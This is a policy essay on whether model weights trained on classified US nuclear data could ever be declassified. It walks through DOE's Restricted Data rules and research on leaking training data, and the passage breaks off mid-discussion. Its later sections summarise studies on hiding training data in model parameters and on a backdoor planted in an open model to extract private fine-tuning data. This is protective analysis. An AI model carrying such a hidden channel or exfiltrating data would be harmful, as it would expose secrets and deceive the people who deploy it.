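# Could model weights trained on nuclear weapons data ever be declassified?

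## Nuclear secrecy, model weights and how the question arose

United States law places information about nuclear weapons in its own category, Restricted Data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of the weapons, the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and certain forms of enriched uranium) and the use of that material to produce energy. An AI model trained on such information may retain some of it in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Nobody can go through weights line by line and strike out what is secret, as a reviewer can with a weapons report. It is therefore an open question whether the Department of Energy (DOE), which administers the category, could ever certify a set of weights as free of nuclear secrets.

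A hypothetical case shows how the question would come up. A weapons laboratory copies a commercial language model onto a classified computer and trains it further on several decades of weapons reports. The model now answers the engineers' questions much better than the original did. Some of the improvement has little to do with weapons. For example, the model writes better code for the laboratory's simulations and gives more accurate answers about how metals age. The laboratory then wants to use it outside the classified network, with university partners who hold no clearances. The reports can stay on the classified network, but the weights are harder to deal with because training on the reports changed them.

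### Why nuclear information is "born secret"

Most government secrets are National Security Information, which is classified only when an official acting under an executive order decides that it needs protection. Restricted Data requires no such decision. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 defined it as "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing their nuclear material, and using that material for power, except what the Atomic Energy Commission judged safe to publish. Congress added weapon design in 1954. DOE and its predecessors have consistently taken "all data" to mean that anything within the definition is classified from the moment somebody creates it, so an official has to act only to declassify it.

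Lawyers and officials call this doctrine "born secret" or "born classified". A group of laboratory and government staff led by James Wright of Sandia National Laboratories traced its history in the Department of Energy's *Report of the Weaponization and Weapons Production and Military Use Working Group* (1997), and pointed out that the words "born classified" do not appear in the Act. The group wanted to abolish the doctrine. By then DOE had declassified a great deal and written many classification guides, which are approved lists of which specific facts are classified and at what level. The group argued that reviewers could rely on these guides and almost never needed the doctrine, and that the burden of proof should move to whoever wanted to classify something.

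DOE's regulations still contain the presumption. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, the rule in force in August 2026 is that new information that falls under the definition counts as Restricted Data until DOE's Director of the Office of Classification makes an initial determination. The working group's argument was good for familiar subjects, where a guide already gives the answer, but it is weaker for a neural network, which can combine facts into an answer that no guide's author foresaw.

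The legal paper *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points out that Restricted Data need not be government data or come from government research, so a private physicist's new work on weapons would also be born secret. As a safeguard, the regulations in the eCFR require the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to determine in writing whether information that private persons generate without a government contract is Restricted Data, and neither official may delegate the decision. This would not help the laboratory in the example, since contractors run the weapons laboratories for DOE. A leak would not help it much either, because unauthorized publication does not automatically declassify information, though it may prompt DOE to consider doing so.

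The best-known court test came in 1979, when the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine, to stop an article on the hydrogen bomb that the activist Howard Morland had pieced together from public sources. A federal judge granted a temporary injunction, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, and no higher court ruled on the doctrine. *AI “Born Secret”?*, a commentary from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, extends the reasoning to language models. It argues that a model that outputs instructions for a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled them from public material. This is an argument about what courts might do, as there is no publicly known court or DOE ruling on the status of a neural network.

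The regulations also distinguish information, meaning facts, data or knowledge, from matter, meaning the documents and electronic files that hold it. The definition of matter applies "regardless of physical form or characteristics", which seems broad enough to cover a file of weights, although it does not mention one. Matter is classified if it "contains or reveals classified information", so a paraphrase of a secret report is as classified as the report if it keeps the same facts.

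### What training leaves in the weights

A language model takes in a stretch of text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the weights so that the tokens that did come next get a higher probability. If θ stands for all the weights together and x₁, …, x_N for the training text, training looks for the θ that makes the average error

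L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

as small as possible. It gets there in many small steps. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the error rises fastest (in practice, an estimate from a small batch of text) and η sets the length of the step.

Pretraining, the first and longest stage, starts with random weights and adjusts them using an enormous body of general text. Fine-tuning continues the same kind of training from the pretrained weights, using a smaller, specialized collection. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) lists fine-tuning among the ways of customizing a model that typically take much less skill and computing power than training one from scratch. A laboratory would therefore start with somebody else's model.

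Weights are so hard to review because of how training changes them. In ordinary fine-tuning, a training step on one page of a weapons report changes a very large number of weights by tiny amounts, and the step on the next page adds its own changes to those. When training ends, the laboratory can subtract the company's original weights from its own to get the exact total change. But that change consists of billions of small numbers, and nothing connects any of them to a particular report or fact.

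Models partly memorize and partly generalize from their training data, with no sharp line between the two. Suppose a model is trained on fifty reports of how fast a metal part corrodes at different humidity levels. It may be able to recite a sentence from one report word for word, especially if the sentence recurs in several. It may also give a good estimate of the corrosion rate at a humidity that none of the reports covers, because training has fitted the weights to the pattern in the figures. Searching the model's answers for copied sentences would find the recited sentence but not the estimate. Since the law protects facts as well as wording, a reviewer would have to consider both.

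Unlike training, giving a model a document as input does not change its weights. A user can paste a report into a conversation, or a search tool can fetch passages from a database and add them to the input (retrieval-augmented generation). The answers may contain secrets, and the laboratory has to guard the records of the session, but the file of weights stays identical, which a checksum can confirm. The session can affect the weights only if someone later uses its records as training text.

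### Suppression, removal and unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it lacked certain data or knowledge. Researchers call the data whose effect they want to take out the forget set. Whether an attempt has worked depends on whether the goal is suppression or removal. After suppression, the knowledge no longer appears in the model's answers, but a person who holds the weights can still recover it, for example by training the model a little further. After removal, the weights give that person no more help than the weights of a model that never had the knowledge. Ordinary questioning may not distinguish suppression from removal.

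The words "exact" and "approximate" describe the unlearning procedure. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the documents, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different weights. Exact unlearning therefore means producing a model with the same statistical distribution as one trained without the forget set. If A(D) is the random result of training on a collection D, and F is the forget set, then an unlearning procedure U is exact if U(A(D)) has the same distribution as A(D∖F), where D∖F is D without F. The usual way to achieve this is to retrain from a point before the model was trained on F. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights to try to come close to that result with a fraction of the computation. It may achieve removal or only suppression.

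Even exact unlearning removes only what the forget set contributed. If a classified fact also appears in a document that the laboratory overlooked and left in the collection, the retrained model can learn it from there.

### What the government has made public

The use of commercial models on nuclear weapons work is well documented. Joshua Keating, who visited Los Alamos National Laboratory in January 2026, reports in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that OpenAI representatives arrived with armed security in May 2025, carrying the weights of o3, a reasoning model, in locked metal briefcases. The weights were for a supercomputer named Venado. That August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado had moved to a classified network and was running o3 there for national security research. OpenAI says researchers at all three weapons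 laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) share the machine. These accounts describe scientists putting questions to o3, and none mentions changing its weights with laboratory data.

*MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2026 that Pentagon officials were discussing secure environments in which AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified data. According to the extract in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, a copy of a model would be trained in an accredited data center. The Department of Defense would keep ownership of the data, and company staff with clearances might see it in rare cases. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* adds that models had until then processed classified data but had not been trained on it, and that the department meant to try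 the method first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

The same reporting raised a security problem that exists even without a public release. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* relates a warning from Aalok Mehta, who led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, that a single model used across the whole department could reveal secrets to staff who lack the right clearance. An unclassified release would make this problem harder, because nobody receiving the model would have a clearance. However, the Pentagon's examples of training data were surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, which are normally National Security Information. The plan is therefore evidence that officials want to train models on classified data in general, but it provides little evidence about nuclear data.

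During 2025, the three US nuclear weapons laboratories built a prototype language model named Chandler, which Sandia announced that December, according to insideHPC's *3 National Security Labs, 1 Federated Learning AI Model*. They used federated learning, a way to train one model on data that never leaves its owner. Each laboratory trains a copy on its own documents and sends out the updated weights. Software averages the three sets and returns the result to the laboratories for the next round. An agreement among the laboratories covers the transfer of weights.

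The laboratories' publications do not make clear whether any of the data was classified. *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson 2026) lists two collections. One consists of about two billion tokens of scientific papers from the public arXiv server, which the team split three ways to compare federated with ordinary training. The other is "actual data from three labs", and its initial set included about 150 million tokens at Sandia. The slides refer to "proprietary" data but do not give its classification. In Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*, Si Hammond of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that runs the weapons program, said the agency "is going to need an enduring capability" to train and retrain models on its classified datasets. The article does not report that the prototype had met this future need.

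The laboratories' stated reasons for the project bear directly on declassification. Carlson explains in the slides that the datasets are hard to share, which limits retrieval, but the knowledge in them is useful, so the team wants to "share the model without sharing the data". The method is attractive because the weights contain useful knowledge, which is also why they would need to be guarded if the documents were secret. Sandia Lab News also mentions plans to ensure that the model will not memorize or replicate the shared data "but still understand it". That might be a sensible goal for commercial or personal records, but it would fall short for Restricted Data, since a model that had generalized from a secret design principle could reveal it without repeating a sentence.

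The computing infrastructure for nuclear data is also growing. On June 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment, built with Amazon Web Services, for information up to the level of Secret/Restricted Data. It is the first cloud authorized to process such data across the whole nuclear weapons enterprise. NNSA listed simulation and secure data analytics among the cloud's uses and said it would host the agency's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI. In the announcement, NNSA did not mention training a model on Restricted Data.

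A sentence in Keating's article comes closest to a public statement that such training has taken place. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, and Keating writes that the resulting information "is now training data for artificial intelligence" that helps the laboratory check its weapons without exploding one. The article does not name a model or dataset, so the phrase could refer to a language model, to a much smaller program that predicts the result of a physical measurement, or loosely to any use of the data with AI. It is too vague to count as confirmation, and there is no confirmed public case of a model trained on Restricted Data. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no such model exists, because the training would take place on classified networks and the laboratories would have little reason to announce it. Given Hammond's stated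 need and the new cloud, the question is unlikely to stay hypothetical for long.

### Four answers to the laboratory's request

The strictest answer is to keep the weights classified permanently, because nobody can show that the nuclear information is gone from them. Supporters of unlearning would remove the nuclear knowledge from the existing weights and then test whether it is gone. Others would keep those weights classified and rebuild the model from a clean starting point, using only data that DOE has cleared. The last answer is to train the model under differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can change the finished model. The laboratory could then state in advance how much the weights could disclose about that record.

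## What the Department of Energy would have to decide

The laboratory could ask DOE to declassify the nuclear facts that its model learned, or only the file of weights. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (Part 1045 of the Code of Federal Regulations), the government-wide rule for Restricted Data, treats these requests separately. One official decides whether information, such as the nuclear facts, no longer warrants protection, and a different official decides whether matter, such as the file, "no longer contains or reveals classified information".

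### Declassifying the facts

If DOE declassified the underlying facts, the weights would have no secrets left to reveal. The Director of DOE's Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security (EHSS) makes that decision. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, DOE may release data that it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security", which allows it to accept some risk in return for a benefit. The 1946 Act was stricter. *Declassifying Classified Information*, a chapter from the early 1990s in a reference work on security classification, explains that data could then be published only "without adversely affecting" the common defense, and that all five Atomic Energy Commissioners had to approve. Relatively little was released under that Act. Congress relaxed the standard in 1954, partly to help civilian industry and partly to let the United States share nuclear information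 with other countries.

The EHSS director evaluates seven criteria, which DOE also uses when it first decides whether new information is Restricted Data:

1. whether the information is so widely known, or so obvious to knowledgeable observers, that classifying it would make the classification system less credible;
2. whether publication would help someone develop countermeasures to a US weapon or otherwise put it at risk;
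3. whether release would significantly help potential adversaries to build or improve nuclear weapons, produce the materials for them or make other military use of nuclear energy;
4. whether it would help terrorists to do similar things;
5. whether publication would harm US foreign relations;
6. whether publication would benefit the public, for example through education, public debate or economic growth;
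7. whether publication would help a government program by cutting its costs or making it more acceptable to the public.

Anyone may send DOE a written proposal to declassify information, but the proposal has to describe that information. The laboratory would find this difficult because it does not know which facts from the reports its model retained. To be safe, it would have to propose declassifying all of them. Weapons reports are likely to include detailed designs of nuclear explosives, which DOE presumes to be Restricted Data even when the weapon has been retired. Approving the proposal would mean declassifying those designs to make the model easier to share, and it is hard to see how the seven criteria could favor that.

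DOE's other presumptions are more encouraging for the laboratory. DOE presumes that mathematics, engineering and materials science are unclassified, along with the properties of uranium, plutonium and most of their alloys at standard temperature and pressure. Much of the improvement the laboratory wants to keep, in coding and in predicting how metals age, may come from this kind of knowledge. However, DOE presumes that the properties of materials under the conditions of a nuclear explosion are classified if they are mainly useful for designing or analyzing weapons. A model trained on weapons reports would probably have learned both the classified and the unclassified properties, possibly from the same page. DOE can also depart from its presumptions in a particular case.

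DOE needs the Department of Defense's agreement to declassify information that relates primarily to the military use of nuclear weapons. Several decades of weapons reports would very likely contain some information of this type. The two departments have moved some of it from Restricted Data to a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name and also requires a joint decision to declassify. If the departments disagree, the Act leaves the decision to the President, as *Declassifying Classified Information* notes.

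### Declassifying the file

The more realistic request is for DOE to keep the facts secret but find that the file no longer contains them. This only makes sense if a file of weights counts as matter, which the regulation defines to include "electronic instances of information or data". When it rewrote the regulation, the Department of Energy (2018) deleted the definition of "document" and used "matter" throughout. DOE said it replaced the older phrase "documents and material" to be consistent with its current policies, so the change does not show that anyone had neural networks in mind. But it does mean the laboratory can no longer argue about whether weights are a "document".

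The most plausible reading of Part 1045 is that weights are matter, and that they are classified matter if a person can get Restricted Data out of them. Part 1045 describes classified information as passing into new matter when somebody generates it "in new form", which is a fair description of what training does to the facts a model retains. Weights are unreadable, and no single number in them contains a fact about a weapon, but that does not make them unclassified. A compressed archive of secret documents is also unreadable as it stands, and it is still classified. The comparison is imperfect, because a computer can restore an archive exactly but cannot do the same for the reports a model was trained on.

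The meaning of "contains or reveals" is less clear for a model, because Part 1045 defines neither verb. If unlearning has only suppressed a secret, the model does not reveal it in ordinary use, but there is a good case that the weights still contain it. A model that was never trained on a secret may still reveal it if it can work it out from public facts. DOE would have to decide how much effort someone with the weights could put into getting a secret out before the model no longer counts as revealing it.

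The laboratory faces another difficulty because the "undue risk" standard, which weighs harm against benefit, applies to declassifying information, not matter. For matter, the only question is whether the file contains or reveals classified information. If that rule is read literally, an argument that the remaining risk is tiny would not be enough. DOE could soften this by writing a classification guide that specifies the tests a model must pass before officials treat it as free of Restricted Data. It would need a guide anyway, because anyone declassifying matter marked as Restricted Data must base the decision on classification guides. Only designated people in DOE, and anyone to whom DOE delegates the authority, may make that decision, and no date or event triggers declassification automatically.

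### The file's route through the system

Suppose the laboratory has applied an unlearning method to its model and wants to give the result to its university partners. The laboratory has had to protect the file since training began. Until someone reviews it, staff must mark it as a working paper and protect it at the highest classification level and category of information it might contain. A review is required once the file has gone more than 180 days without a change, or earlier if it leaves the group that made it or goes into permanent storage.

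An RD Derivative Classifier carries out the review. This trained person, who may be a contractor's employee, applies DOE's existing decisions to particular items and cannot make new ones. The classifier looks for a classification guide, a classification bulletin or a source document with a classification label on each paragraph. Classifiers may only work in subjects where they have expertise. A model trained on several decades of reports covers every subject in them, so the laboratory would probably need a group of classifiers.

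If the classifier finds no guidance that applies, the question goes to the agency's RD Management Official, who may know of other guidance. If the official knows of none, they must forward the file to the Director of DOE's Office of Classification. The director has 30 days to determine whether existing guidance already classifies the information. If it does not, the director makes an initial determination using the seven criteria and must report the result within 90 days of receiving the file. In the meantime, the laboratory must protect the file at least as Secret Restricted Data. The cloud that NNSA opened in June 2026 can hold data at that level.

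This procedure could easily leave the laboratory not knowing whether the file contains classified information. DOE's guides surely classify many of the facts in the weapons reports, so the director could correctly reply within 30 days that the information is already classified and send the laboratory the relevant guides. The director does have the power to decide whether the file contains that information, since Part 1045 provides for a determination "that the matter contains RD" where guidance is lacking. But the deadlines apply to classification, so DOE has no deadline for answering a laboratory that asks it to find that a file no longer contains Restricted Data.

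Laboratory staff could get deadlines for a response by presenting the request as a formal challenge. Part 1045 encourages anyone with access to Restricted Data to challenge a classification they believe is wrong, and it protects employees who do so from retribution. The agency receiving the challenge must give an initial response within 60 days. A challenger who is dissatisfied with the response, or has received none after 180 days, may appeal to the Director of the Office of Classification and then to the EHSS director. Challengers can also go directly to the Office of Classification at any time.

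The rules make it easier to classify a file than to declassify it. A derivative classifier can classify the weights based on a single labeled report from the training data, even if no guide mentions models. The same classifier may not use that report to lower the weights' classification level, and DOE cannot declassify the file without a guide. The laboratory could therefore have a properly classified file and no existing rule under which to release it. DOE must also incorporate initial determinations into its guides where appropriate, so the first ruling on such a file may affect many others. That would give officials a reason to rule cautiously.

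Even if DOE agrees that the Restricted Data can be removed, the laboratory's classifier may not remove classified portions or markings from anything intended for public release. Under § 1045.150, the laboratory must submit the item to DOE, which reviews it and removes the portions and markings itself. Read literally, this would require DOE staff to perform the unlearning. It would be more practical for the laboratory to do the technical work and submit the resulting weights as new matter, and for DOE to decide whether to remove the markings. Sharing a file with a few university researchers may not count as public release, but this would not help the laboratory much, because a classifier can remove portions for restricted use only if the item has labeled portions, and uncleared researchers could not receive the file until it was unclassified.

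Even a finding that the weights contain no Restricted Data might not be enough to release them. The reports could also contain Formerly Restricted Data, which officials in either DOE or the Department of Defense may declassify in a document or file. If they contain ordinary National Security Information, the laboratory would have to mark the file under the executive order that governs that information. Reports about foreign nuclear programs could also contain Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information, which DOE shares with the Director of National Intelligence. One file of weights may mix all of these categories, and an unlearning method aimed at weapon designs would not necessarily affect the other information.

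### Where the procedures assume a document

DOE usually reviews a document by marking what is classified and removing it, which it cannot do with weights. It must conduct a "line-by-line review" when a member of the public requests a classified item, but the laboratory's own request does not formally require one. DOE would still need another way to find out what the file contains.

A similar problem arises with portion marking, which gives each "reasonably segregable" part of a document, such as a paragraph or a sentence, its own classification label. Agencies may choose whether to do this for Restricted Data. Weights can't be divided this way because particular numbers don't correspond to particular reports, so an official could at best label the whole file. Part 1045 already allows this for unusual formats such as photographs and flash drives, whose markings need only follow the standard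 "to the extent practicable" but must alert anyone who holds or opens the item.

The rules on combinations of facts are more serious for a model. In classification by association, two or more unclassified facts become classified when someone combines them in a particular way. For example, a list of what a site produces and a photograph of one of its buildings might both be public, but together reveal which component that building makes. In classification by compilation, a large number of unclassified items become classified because of their selection, arrangement or completeness. A thousand purchase orders might together show how much of a material a plant uses, even if no single order does. A derivative classifier may classify a compilation if a classification guide has a topic that covers it. If no topic applies, only the Director of the Office of Classification may do so for Restricted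 Data.

A compilation is never portion marked, which makes sense for the purchase orders because no single one is secret. A reviewer can still release the orders separately or withhold some of them, but a model has no separate items to withhold. The rule could also cover a model trained on no secret documents, if its training collection was large and well chosen enough, so training only on unclassified laboratory papers might not avoid classification. However, a compilation is valuable because it is complete, and a model retains an incomplete and sometimes inaccurate version of its training data, so the case for classifying the collection would be stronger than the case for classifying the weights.

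Association is harder to apply to a model, because it might combine two facts only when a user asks the right question. A report that puts the facts side by side already contains the connection. If a model can produce the connection but hasn't yet, it is unclear whether the weights are classified or only the answer would be. DOE could reasonably treat the weights as classified if an ordinary question is enough to produce the connection. Its case would be weaker if the user had to supply most of the reasoning, since any textbook containing the two facts might then be classified on the same grounds.

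The company's original model was trained on data from the internet, and open literature can contain information that is still classified. Anyone with access to Restricted Data who uses such information in a new document or other material must have the result reviewed, and must not confirm that a public statement is accurate or classified. Certifying the laboratory's weights as free of Restricted Data could require checking what information the model contained before the laboratory trained it further. If DOE then removed some of that information, anyone could compare the released model with the original and see which public claims the government had taken out.

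An agency may ask the Director of DOE's Office of Classification for an "equivalency", which is permission to meet the purpose of a procedural rule by another method. The agency must explain why it needs one and propose the alternative. Testing the weights could conceivably replace reading a document. But equivalencies cover only procedures, so the file still could not contain or reveal classified information. DOE would have to decide what test results satisfy that requirement before it could approve a test.

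Part 1045 also recommends putting the classified parts of a document in a separate addendum when an author wants the rest to be widely available. The nearest equivalent for a model would be an add-on file that holds everything learned from the weapons reports and leaves the original weights unchanged. The laboratory could share the original weights and guard the add-on. But it would have to plan this before training, and its university partners would receive none of the improvement that came from the reports.

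### How much doubt helps the laboratory

Section 1045.70 seems to favor release. It bars the Director of the Office of Classification from making an initial determination to classify information if there is "significant doubt about the need to classify the information". The laboratory might argue that this clearly covers its treated weights, because nobody can be sure that they contain any secrets.

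This argument applies the rule to the wrong kind of doubt. The rule covers doubt about whether a piece of new information needs protection. DOE settled that question for the weapon designs in the reports when it classified them long ago. The doubt here is about whether the file still contains those designs, and in that case the default is to keep protecting the file. Staff have to protect a file that potentially contains Restricted Data until someone reviews it, and a file already marked as Restricted Data remains classified until an authorized person acts. An official who cannot tell whether the designs are gone therefore has no basis for removing the markings.

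The provision that prevents DOE from classifying information when the need for secrecy is in doubt mentions only an initial determination. A more careful version of the argument could extend it to information that is already classified, since the EHSS director uses the same seven criteria to classify and declassify. DOE must also review its guides at least every five years and declassify anything that no longer meets the standard. Even if DOE accepted this argument, the laboratory would gain only where the need for secrecy was itself doubtful, as it might be for some findings about aging metals.

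The provision could be useful for information that the model derived itself. If the model combined results from several reports into an estimate that appears in none of them, the estimate might be born secret. The director would still have to consider whether it needs protection, and significant doubt would prevent its classification. The same reasoning might help with a new compilation. But neither result would allow the weights to be declassified if they also contained information that was already classified.

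### Requests from outside and the limits on appeal

A university or a journalist could try to obtain the weights by requesting a mandatory declassification review, which lets the public ask DOE to examine a particular classified item. *DOE-Specific Procedures for MDR Requests*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, excludes the most likely case, which is matter that contains Restricted Data on the engineering or design of nuclear weapons but no National Security Information. Oddly, weights trained only on weapon designs would be exempt from review, but adding some ordinary military secrets to the training data would remove this exemption. DOE would then have to review the mixed file line by line.

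When DOE accepts a request, it can decline to repeat any review it completed in the previous two years. This saves work for paper reports, whose contents stay the same. It is less suitable for weights, because better methods of testing a model could appear within months and change DOE's conclusion about the same file.

A requester who is refused has 60 days to appeal to the EHSS director, whose decision on Restricted Data is final within the government. For National Security Information, the requester can then appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. The panel has no authority over Restricted Data, and DOE must delete any such data from a mixed item before sending it the remainder. DOE can black out the nuclear paragraphs in a paper document, but it would have to reliably remove the nuclear knowledge from model weights. Whether anyone can do that is disputed, so the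 panel would probably never see the weights.

Freedom of Information Act requests follow a separate process, in which appeals go to DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals. An appeal would give the requester another chance to argue for the file's release, but DOE would still apply its current classification guidance.

### The rules that do not exist yet

The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also called DOE P 203.1, does not explain what happens to a model's classification after training, though several of its rules are related. DOE employees and contractors must follow the markings and security controls on any data they use to train a model, and consult a classification expert if they are unsure about the status of something they plan to put into one. Controls on who can use or fine-tune a model must match the sensitivity of the data, and users must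 document where the data came from. If a model's output discloses controlled data, staff follow the existing procedures for spills.

None of these requirements determines the status of the weights, and the policy probably would not apply to the laboratory's model. It excludes generative AI used for basic or applied research, or as a component of a national security system, and a classified weapons network is almost certainly such a system. The laboratory's contractor staff also remain under older rules for their use of these tools. Part 1045 and DOE's security orders still apply to the model, but this leaves the people who most need guidance on trained weights relying on rules written for documents. The documentation requirement would still be worth following, because a reviewer who knows which reports went into the model has a much better idea of what to look for.

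The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Compliance Plan* (2025) says that DOE encourages its staff to share code and models internally, and that its Office of Scientific and Technical Information works with other offices to ensure that DOE releases data without unintended disclosure. That check is useful for a dataset, but the plan does not explain how anyone would perform it on weights that may disclose data without containing a copy of it.

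The government has also considered putting an expiry date on Part 1045. On May 29, 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) published a rule, following an executive order on deregulation, under which Part 1045 would have expired on July 13, 2031 unless DOE extended it. Most other regulations in the package would have expired after one year, but DOE gave Part 1045 and six others five years because they help protect its personnel, facilities, materials and information. State Attorneys General objected that DOE had not shown good cause for using a fast-track procedure. DOE withdrew the rule on July 9, 2026, four days before it was due to take effect, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating*. An identical proposal, the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), was still pending in July, and Part 1045 contained no expiry date in August.

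If DOE adopts the proposal, an expiry would remove the procedures through which the laboratory could ask for a decision, unless DOE replaced them. The laboratory's weights would remain classified, because Restricted Data is classified under the Atomic Energy Act, which would still be in force.

DOE does not appear to have published a classification guide or bulletin on AI models, which is the most important gap for now. This is weak evidence that none exists, because agencies must limit even unclassified guides and bulletins to people who need them for their work. If none exists, DOE would have to write one before any official could declassify the laboratory's file, and the guide would have to specify what evidence shows that a model no longer contains or reveals a secret.

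## The case that the weights stay classified permanently

If DOE wrote a guide for trained models, the strictest version would need only one rule, that weights trained on Restricted Data stay classified for as long as the facts in that data do. For weapon designs, that may be forever. The argument for this rule is that training may have left secrets in the weights, where nobody can look for them line by line. DOE cannot get the file back after releasing it, and anyone who receives it can study it indefinitely with any tool. Methods of extracting information also keep improving, so a test that finds nothing today is weak evidence about what somebody will find in twenty years.

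Under this argument, the weights can stay classified without anyone showing that the file contains a particular secret. The burden of proof is on the laboratory, as it already is under Part 1045 for a file that potentially contains Restricted Data.

### When weights might be "born secret"

In their Princeton CITP commentary, Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson apply the born-secret doctrine to a model's weights as well as its answers. They argue that weights might be "born secret" if they hold nuclear information in a form the public can retrieve. The weights would then be classified from the moment training encoded the information.

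Zhang and Henderson treat open and closed models differently. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and can filter the answers. If the filter works, perhaps only the unfiltered answers would be secret, not the model. The developer of an open model publishes the weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without a filter. The laboratory wants to give the weights to its university partners, so its model would count as open even if only a few people received them.

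They also suggest that classification might cover only the weights "attributable to the nuclear information". Since nobody can tell which weights those are, in practice the whole file would be classified.

Zhang and Henderson's argument only partly supports the strict rule. It depends on whether someone can retrieve the information, so weights from which no one can retrieve it would not be born secret. The argument also applies to models that learned nuclear information from public sources, and the two think some models may already have been born secret in this way. They take this as a reason to doubt that restricting information is the right tool. Someone who wants to keep the laboratory's weights classified can use their legal reasoning, but still needs evidence that training data can be retrieved from weights.

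### How training data leaks

Staff at the weapons laboratories were discussing such evidence years before anyone brought them a commercial language model. In June 2019, three Sandia researchers gave a talk at Los Alamos subtitled "Machine Learning is a Leaky Black Box". A black box is a model whose users see only its inputs and outputs. The slides, *An Overview of Training Data Security Vulnerabilities* (Kegelmeyer, Wendt and Safta, 2019), use a small model that detects defects in optics to illustrate several ways private training data can leak.

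In the simplest case, a model that predicts text may memorize a rare string from its training data, such as a social security number. Given the words that usually come before such a number, it may assign unusually high probabilities to the correct digits.

Model inversion works backwards from a model to a representation of its training data. In the Sandia example, an attacker knows the name of a person in a face-recognition system but not the person's face. The attacker keeps adjusting an image until the system identifies it as that person with high confidence. The result is a representative face, not a particular photograph. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, planned a program on this threat for 2019 to 2021. According to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts new BAA for SAILS program*, the goal was to give model builders confidence that their models would not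 inadvertently reveal sensitive information.

With access to the parameters, an attacker can sometimes recover the actual training examples. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, did this for small classifiers that sort images into two classes. They relied on a theoretical result: under certain conditions, training pushes the parameters θ toward a weighted sum of contributions from individual examples. Up to scale,

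θ ≈ Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(θ; xᵢ)

where xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ is its label (+1 or −1), f is the network's output, ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, and λᵢ is the weight of that example. The researchers knew θ and searched for images that would make the equation hold. In some cases they recovered a significant fraction of the training set. Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks*, extended the method to more classes and found preliminary evidence that it works on a model trained on 5,000 images. Nobody has shown that this kind of reconstruction works on a large language model.

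Data can also leak from a model because somebody hid it there. In *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017) imagined a malicious supplier of training software who never sees the data but later obtains the model. In one experiment, they wrote compressed and encrypted training text into the last binary digits of a text classifier's parameters. The classifier held about 57 million bits of this text, or 70% of its training set, and was as accurate as before. In another, they could see only the answers of a model that classified faces as male or female, which gave them one bit per question. They still reconstructed 17 complete face images, and hiding the images lowered the model's accuracy by half a percentage point.

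Testing the model's performance would not detect either attack. Rounding the parameters would destroy data hidden in their last digits, but Song and colleagues also hid data in the parameters' plus and minus signs, which rounding would mostly preserve.

This threat could apply even if the laboratory ran its own training, because it would probably depend on outside software and somebody else's model. The three laboratories' federated prototype uses Meta's Llama 3.1 as the model and Nvidia FLARE as the main training framework, according to slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2026). There is no sign that anyone has tampered with either. But *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) shows that the creator of an open model can plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that later lets the creator extract other people's private fine-tuning data. Under ideal conditions, the attack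 perfectly recovered nearly all of the training queries using only the fine-tuned model's answers.

The Sandia speakers called their list of remedies "a distressingly shallow set of ideas". They recommended learning about differential privacy, being wary of other people's code, avoiding networks pretrained by others, and using no more parameters or numerical precision than necessary. They also advised their audience to inspect the models they built, but warned that tools for doing so were scarce.

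Nearly four years later, Kegelmeyer (2023) used the same heading and made the same remark about tools in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk at a DOE conference. He also warned that explaining a model's decisions makes leaks worse. For example, if a system that identifies vehicles as friend or foe outputs its confidence in every category, an attacker might recover sensitive training images of enemy vehicles. Outputting only "enemy tank" protects against that. The laboratory's proposal would expose more than either kind of output, because anyone who receives the weights can calculate any output and see every intermediate step.

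Both talks mainly survey other people's research, most of it on models far smaller than today's. They are good evidence that experts inside the weapons laboratories had no satisfactory remedy, but they do not measure how much a language model leaks.

### What researchers have extracted from language models

Copyright disputes have prompted some of the most careful measurements, because a book gives researchers a known text to compare with a model's output. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models. They took overlapping passages of 100 tokens from each book and calculated the probability that a model, given the first 50 tokens, would produce the next 50 exactly:

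p = Pr(x₅₁ | x₁, …, x₅₀) × Pr(x₅₂ | x₁, …, x₅₁) × … × Pr(x₁₀₀ | x₁, …, x₉₉)

They counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%. This threshold is demanding because the model has to give each token a probability of about 87% on average to reach it. As a check, they tested Llama models on four books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold.

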